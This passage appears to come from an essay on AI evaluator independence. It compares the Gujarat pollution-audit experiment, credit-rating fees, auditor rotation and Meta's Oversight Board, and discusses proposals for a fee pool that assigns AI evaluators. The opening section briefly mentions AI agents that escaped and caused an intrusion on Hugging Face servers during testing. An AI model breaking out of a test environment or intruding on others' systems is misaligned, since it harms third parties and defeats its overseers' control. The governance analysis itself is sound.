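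METR's November report shows the limits of an evaluator's influence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its research. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed it (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR could not declare the threshold crossed or impose any consequences. Sam McCandlish, who is in charge of applying the policy at Anthropic, said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood (statement reproduced by ETV Bharat). Twenty-five days after METR's report, Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run. The report may have contributed to that decision, but outsiders can't tell how much.

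Publication can still change what managers do, because a manager who ignores a public warning can't later claim she didn't know. It works best when the evaluator can publish quickly and name the system, which Transluce cannot do for OpenAI's internal models.

If OpenAI's managers do not resolve a problem with access or redactions, Transluce can also complain directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release. But a delay would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because the agents did the damage during a test.

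An evaluator who saw agents escaping would also need a faster remedy than a report or a committee meeting. OpenAI could extend its 30-minute rule for severe alerts to warnings from embedded evaluators. The evaluators could then trigger a pause without taking control of training, and a false alarm would take up about half an hour of OpenAI staff time.

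## What changes when the overseen party no longer chooses and pays its overseer

Anthropic and OpenAI chose which outside evaluators to admit, and either company can decline to invite them back. A law could require someone else to choose and pay the evaluator. The best evidence on what would happen comes from factories in western India, where four economists and a pollution regulator tested this arrangement.

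### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. Most of the factories in the experiment made textiles. Each factory hires and pays a private audit firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules are strict on paper, requiring audit teams to renew their certificates every two years and allowing the board to strike off auditors who file false reports.

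*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all described the audits as unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (then $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the readings they reported.

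The researchers and the board changed the system for about half of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, which they picked at random. For two years, these plants had a different kind of audit:

- Assignment: the researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result.
- Payment: a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
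- Back-checks: staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same engineers to a sample of those plants too, and compared the engineers' readings with the auditors'. The table shows how many readings for particulate matter (the dust and soot from a boiler's chimney) were just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

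| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

If auditors had reported honestly, the two columns would nearly match. At the plants that chose their own auditor, the engineers found 59% of readings above the limit, while the auditors reported only 7%. The auditors had evidently made up readings that would pass without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued, since assigned auditors still put far too many readings just under the limit.

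Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported higher pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore came from firms changing their behavior when their income no longer depended on the plant, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The Gujarat experiment therefore tests deliberate misreporting more than sincere bias. An auditor who invents a reading knows that she is inventing it, but the agents in Moore and colleagues' valuation experiments seemed to believe their biased figures, and how they earned their fee made no significant difference. Changing who pays might do less to correct an overseer who sincerely misreads the evidence, although an auditor assigned by lottery also has less reason to take the factory's side in the first place.

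Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, when the researchers surveyed all the plants about six months after the last audits. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, but the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings. Capping the most extreme values lowered the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers defend the larger figure on the grounds that those plants had a history of violations.

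### Which part of the reform worked

Each plant got either the whole package or none, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. A flat fee from a central pool would achieve little if factories could still shop around for a lenient auditor. Random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples. Back-checks would have only a weak effect on an auditor who still needed a reputation for leniency to win clients.

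Two findings, neither from random assignment, hint at which parts of the reform mattered. The pollution that auditors reported at the assigned plants fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. Something else could have caused the jump, but it would have had to change at the same time and affect only the assigned plants. Audit firms whose readings the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at plants still under the old system. Both findings suggest that checking the auditors contributed to the reform's effect. A government that copied the central pool but left out the back-checks would be relying on a reform that nobody tested.

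The pool also held money that the researchers had raised for the study. A permanent scheme would have to charge somebody instead, and factories that had paid 24,000 rupees for a worthless audit might object to paying 45,000 rupees for an honest one.

### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. In the 1970s the two largest American agencies made the opposite change to Gujarat's by charging the companies that issued the bonds instead of investors. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974. For the four years in between, the same bond could have a Moody's rating that its issuer had paid for and an S&P rating that investors had paid for.

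Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had weaker credit, and so had more to gain from a generous rating. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in the economy can't easily explain the change.

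Jiang and colleagues estimated a modest average increase of about 20% of a rating category, as if S&P had moved one bond in five up a full category. That lowered the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year. The comparison also can't show which ratings were right, since S&P may have been too generous after 1974 or too harsh before it.

Raters paid by investors may be too harsh, because investors have stakes of their own. An investor who holds a bond wants a high rating, while one about to buy it would prefer a low one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes a study in which participants' ratings leaned towards their investor client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might scrutinise the rating. The researchers call this evidence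 preliminary, but it is a reason not to assume that a payer is neutral just because it isn't the overseen party.

Ownership can matter as much as fees. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to the bonds of companies in which these two shareholders had important investments, and that the gap grew with the size and length of the investment. A law that changed who pays for ratings would not remove this stake. The finding also makes the worry that donors could influence AI evaluators more plausible, although a donor has less formal power over an evaluator than a large shareholder has over a company.

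The think tank PPI defends the issuer's fee. It compared issuer-paid ratings with investor-paid and government-sponsored ones, and concluded that issuer-paid ratings give the market a stronger and less biased signal despite the conflict of interest. As evidence, PPI points out that better-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years, even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. But this shows only that the agencies ranked securities in roughly the right order. If an agency rated every security two grades too high, the safer ones would still have the better ratings, and investors would still take on more risk than they knew.

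### Changing the auditor every few years

Mandatory rotation is a milder reform, in which the overseen party still chooses and pays its auditor but has to replace it after a fixed time. An auditor who will lose the client anyway has less to gain by pleasing it. Three former chairmen of the SEC, the American financial regulator, testified in favour of rotation in 2002, when Congress was tightening the rules for auditors, but Congress did not adopt it.

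Gujarat's rotation rule already barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but auditors still falsely cleared 29% of readings at the plants that chose them. Because the rule applied to every plant, it is unclear whether the audits would have been even worse without it. Rotation clearly wasn't enough to make the audits reliable, since a firm that had to leave one plant needed another to hire it, and a reputation for leniency helped.

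Rotation also sacrifices expertise, because auditors learn a system by working on it. Suppose an auditor finds 50% of the serious faults in her first year with a system, 70% in her second and 80% in every later year. Over ten years she finds 76% on average, but a series of auditors who each stay for three years finds only about 67%. Replacing them every three years is then worthwhile only if it makes them at least 14% more likely to report what they find. An auditor who hides half of the faults she finds would only have to report 57% of them instead of 50%, but one who already reports 90% can't improve by 14%, so rotation would make oversight worse.

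Changing auditors is probably more disruptive for AI systems than for factory chimneys, since a new auditor may need months to understand how a company trains and monitors its models. Keeping some team members on for an extra year would preserve some of that knowledge, but also some of the auditor's relationship with the company.

### A fee pool for AI evaluators

The AI proposal closest to Gujarat's system comes from Kalkar and colleagues, who want a law to stop companies from choosing the evaluators they pay for. Companies would instead pay compulsory fees into a fund, and an administrator would use it to choose and pay an independent verification organisation for each evaluation. American drug companies have paid similar fees since 1992 for the government's review of their clinical trials, and listed companies pay for the body that inspects their auditors.

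Evaluators would compete for each job by submitting a plan of their tests. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would first reject inadequate plans and only then compare prices, so that an evaluator could not win by offering inadequate tests at a low price. The company could object to an evaluator for a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay the evaluator for reaching agreed milestones, such as delivering the evidence, and would pay nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

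This would remove an evaluator's hope of winning repeat business from the developer, the stake that caused the problem in Gujarat, but she could still own shares in the company, have friends there or hope for a job there. Kalkar and colleagues would deal with some of these stakes separately, by excluding evaluators who own shares in the company and forbidding verification organisations to sell it advice. The pool also creates a new stake, because evaluators would depend on the administrator for work, which is an improvement only if the administrator rewards accuracy.

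Gujarat's engineers could check the accuracy of a reading by repeating it at the same chimney. An AI evaluator's conclusion, for instance that a model is unlikely to deceive its users, has no such simple check, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many questions about AI still lack a reliable method of measurement. They propose periodic reviews of evaluators' work instead, including some evaluations picked at random. Evaluators with good reviews would get more assignments, and those with serious or repeated failures would be suspended.

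The fund would also keep a reserve to pay for repeat evaluations, which neither the company nor the original evaluator could veto. These are the nearest equivalent to back-checks, but the administrator would pay for them only in response to documented risks or evidence. Repeating a random share of evaluations as well would probably deter more carelessness, because evaluators would know that even an unremarkable report might be checked.

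### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals over posts, through a trust, and Meta cannot take the money back. The trust first received $130 million to cover six years. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the trust's own legal entity employs the board's members, and nobody can end a member's contract without the consent of trustees who serve fixed terms. A member who rules against Meta therefore doesn't risk her pay.

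The board as a whole is less secure, because it relies on Meta to add money to the trust. The first grant averages about $22 million a year. To earn that much indefinitely at a 4% return, the trust would need about $540 million, four times what Meta first put in. Until the trust is that large, the board's members have a collective interest in keeping Meta's goodwill, even if none of them has a personal one.

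Meta must obey the board's rulings on individual posts. In 2022, for example, the board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that a partly automated system had removed. But the board can only recommend changes to the system itself. Yoshino and Lemos, who are board members, report more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and say that Meta has fully or partly adopted about 75% of the recommendations. The 75% figure is the board's own count, and partial adoption could mean anything from most of a proposal to a small piece.

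Yoshino and Lemos want AI developers to create similar bodies, with irrevocable funding and members whom the company can remove only for good cause. Their own board's reputation benefits if others copy it, but these protections are sensible whoever proposes them. However, a body that ruled on one output at a time would not suit a company whose main danger is a model that breaks into other people's servers during a test.

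### Laux's principles of distrust

Johann Laux starts from the idea that citizens can trust a democracy because its institutions are built on distrust of the people who run them. Elections, courts and limited terms are safeguards against officials who may be incompetent or self-interested. He applies this idea to the people who oversee AI. The last column of the table shows how his principles apply to the kinds of stake that overseers have.

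| Principle | What it asks for | Effect on an overseer's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Written reasons for using the system, and evidence that its overseers can do their job | Makes it harder to keep a system just because one chose it |
| Periodical mandates | Limited terms for outside auditors | Weakens the hope of keeping a client |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide together | Dilutes one member's stake, unless the others share it |
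| Limited competence of institutions | Several bodies that check each other | Limits the interest any one body has in gaining power |
| Justiciability and accountability | Rights to appeal, and possibly to sue a careless overseer | Makes the overseer bear more of the harm |
| Transparency | Publication of how oversight works and how well | Removes no stake, but lets others see its effects |

Laux expects his principles to improve overseers' incentives more reliably than their competence, and he recognises that the principles can conflict, as rotation does with expertise. He wrote them mainly for public bodies. They are based on democratic theory and reasoning about institutions, so they are proposals to test more than proven remedies.

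Whether adding overseers makes oversight more independent depends on who they are. The EU's AI Act requires at least two people to confirm the results of some biometric identification systems. In the benefits office, a panel of three caseworkers who all reported to the manager would have the same reason as a single caseworker not to challenge her software. A panel of one caseworker, one claimants' adviser and one outside statistician would be much harder for her to influence.

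Laux also suggests that competition between oversight providers could keep them from becoming too powerful. This is risky if the overseen party chooses the provider, and safer if someone else does. Before the 2008 crisis, as Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

### Approval before the purchase

Green would intervene much earlier, before an agency has a system to defend. The agency would first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision. A decision that needs a lot of individual judgement is a poor candidate, and Green would ban some uses outright, however accurate the software. The agency would then have to show by experiment that its staff can do the oversight it plans to assign them. Green suggests testing ordinary people in a laboratory first, because that is quick and cheap, and then testing the professionals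 who will use the system. Green also suggests monitoring those professionals after the system is in place.

The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the agency could use the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must publish a report on any technology they want to use, and the city council discusses it at an open meeting and votes.

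The main advantage of Green's procedure is its timing. Before the purchase, the benefits manager has no savings to protect and no record to justify, so admitting that caseworkers can't spot a bad fraud score would do her little harm. Eighteen months later, the same admission could damage her career. The procedure also puts the leaders' names on the decision, which makes it harder for them to blame a caseworker afterwards.

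The agency would still write the report and might run the experiments itself, and a manager who already wants the software has a reason to design an easy test. Having an outside body run the experiments would help. The elected body may have a stake too. Michigan's legislators used money from fraud penalties to balance the budget, and Australian ministers had counted on Robodebt's savings. Once councillors have voted for a system, they also share responsibility for it and may be slower to admit a mistake. To address this, the council could approve a system for two years at a time, so that keeping it required a new vote and new evidence.

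### What outsiders know

The most common objection to outside overseers, that they know less than insiders, doesn't explain the false pollution readings in Gujarat. The firms that had invented them were able to take real ones once someone paid them enough and checked their work. But measuring pollution takes a day with standard equipment, while an evaluator who wants to know whether a company ignored warnings about its model needs access to records and staff that the company controls.

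Changing who pays the overseer does not by itself give the overseer access to the information it needs. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside contractor, FAST Enterprises, for data from its fraud system. The state's auditors did not depend on the agency for their fees, but Kalkar and colleagues describe how the agency failed to give them complete and timely data, which hampered their audits.

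Kalkar and colleagues therefore add an arbitrator who could order a company to hand over information and whose decision would be final. They would also let an evaluator report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company could not pass by withholding records. This second rule would be easy to adopt and could apply to voluntary evaluations immediately. It would work best if regulators and customers treated "insufficient evidence" as a reason to hold back, because a company might otherwise prefer that result to a bad one.

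### Captured regulators

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. If a captured regulator takes over choosing a company's auditor, the choice is still made by a party with a conflict of interest. FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own inspectors, although Boeing did not pay their salaries.

Duflo and colleagues considered whether factories in Gujarat had captured the state by persuading it to set limits they could only just meet. If so, the factories' true emissions would have clustered below the limit, as the auditors' readings did. The engineers found no such cluster, so the auditors' readings were false and the state had not simply set the limits to fit the factories.

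A central administrator is an attractive target for capture because an industry that wins it over could spoil every audit instead of just one company's. Kalkar and colleagues propose keeping companies and evaluators out of the administrator's management, having a public body approve its budget, and publishing an independent audit of its accounts every year. These protections are useful, but a committee that compares bids still has a lot of discretion. Drawing lots among the qualified bidders, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would leave lobbyists much less to influence.

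No method of assigning evaluators helps if all the qualified ones think alike. Kalkar and colleagues warn that few people have the necessary skills, and that many of those who do share professional circles and views about risk with the developers' staff. A lottery among 20 such evaluators would be fair to them, but the public would get much the same opinion whoever was picked. Training people from other fields would take longer than setting up a fund, but it is the only one of these measures that would widen the range of opinion.

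### Findings and the power to act

Gujarat's auditors could not close a factory either, but they sent their readings to the board, which could fine a plant, shut it or cut off its water and electricity. In the year before the experiment, the board had disconnected about 10% of the plants at least once. Factories therefore had reason to care whether the information the board received was true.

The pattern of the reductions supports this explanation. The board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and those were the plants that cleaned up. Plants slightly over the limit faced milder penalties and hardly changed. Honest audits reduced pollution where the board was ready to act on them, so they might have achieved very little under a regulator that never punished anyone.

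Kalkar and colleagues similarly want evaluators' findings to be "evidence, not verdicts". Regulators and courts would decide on penalties, insurers could charge more for a risky system, and buyers could refuse it. Separating these roles reduces the pressure on evaluators, who would face far more of it over each finding if they could block a product worth billions. But it also makes their usefulness depend on whether the others act on the findings. For the benefits office, a truthful count of wrongful suspensions would matter most if the city had decided beforehand at what error rate it would switch the software off.

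### How to test this on AI auditors

Kalkar and colleagues list the effect of conflicts of interest on AI evaluators' judgement as a subject for further research, and they suggest building on earlier work in auditing and professional judgement. The case for a fee pool in AI therefore still relies on comparisons with factory audits and bond ratings.

A city that requires audits of hiring software could repeat the Gujarat experiment by assigning auditors to half of the employers at random and letting the rest choose their own. There are too few developers of the most capable models for an exact copy, but a regulator could have two teams assess the same model, one chosen by the company and one picked at random, and compare their reports over several years.

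Either test would need a way to tell which auditor was right, and one way is to plant faults. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. They didn't need to do this, because pollution varies by itself and engineers can measure it again. Planting faults in software would be fairly easy. A regulator could alter a hiring tool to reject qualified applicants from certain postcodes, give auditors a copy, and count how many found the fault and how many of those reported it.
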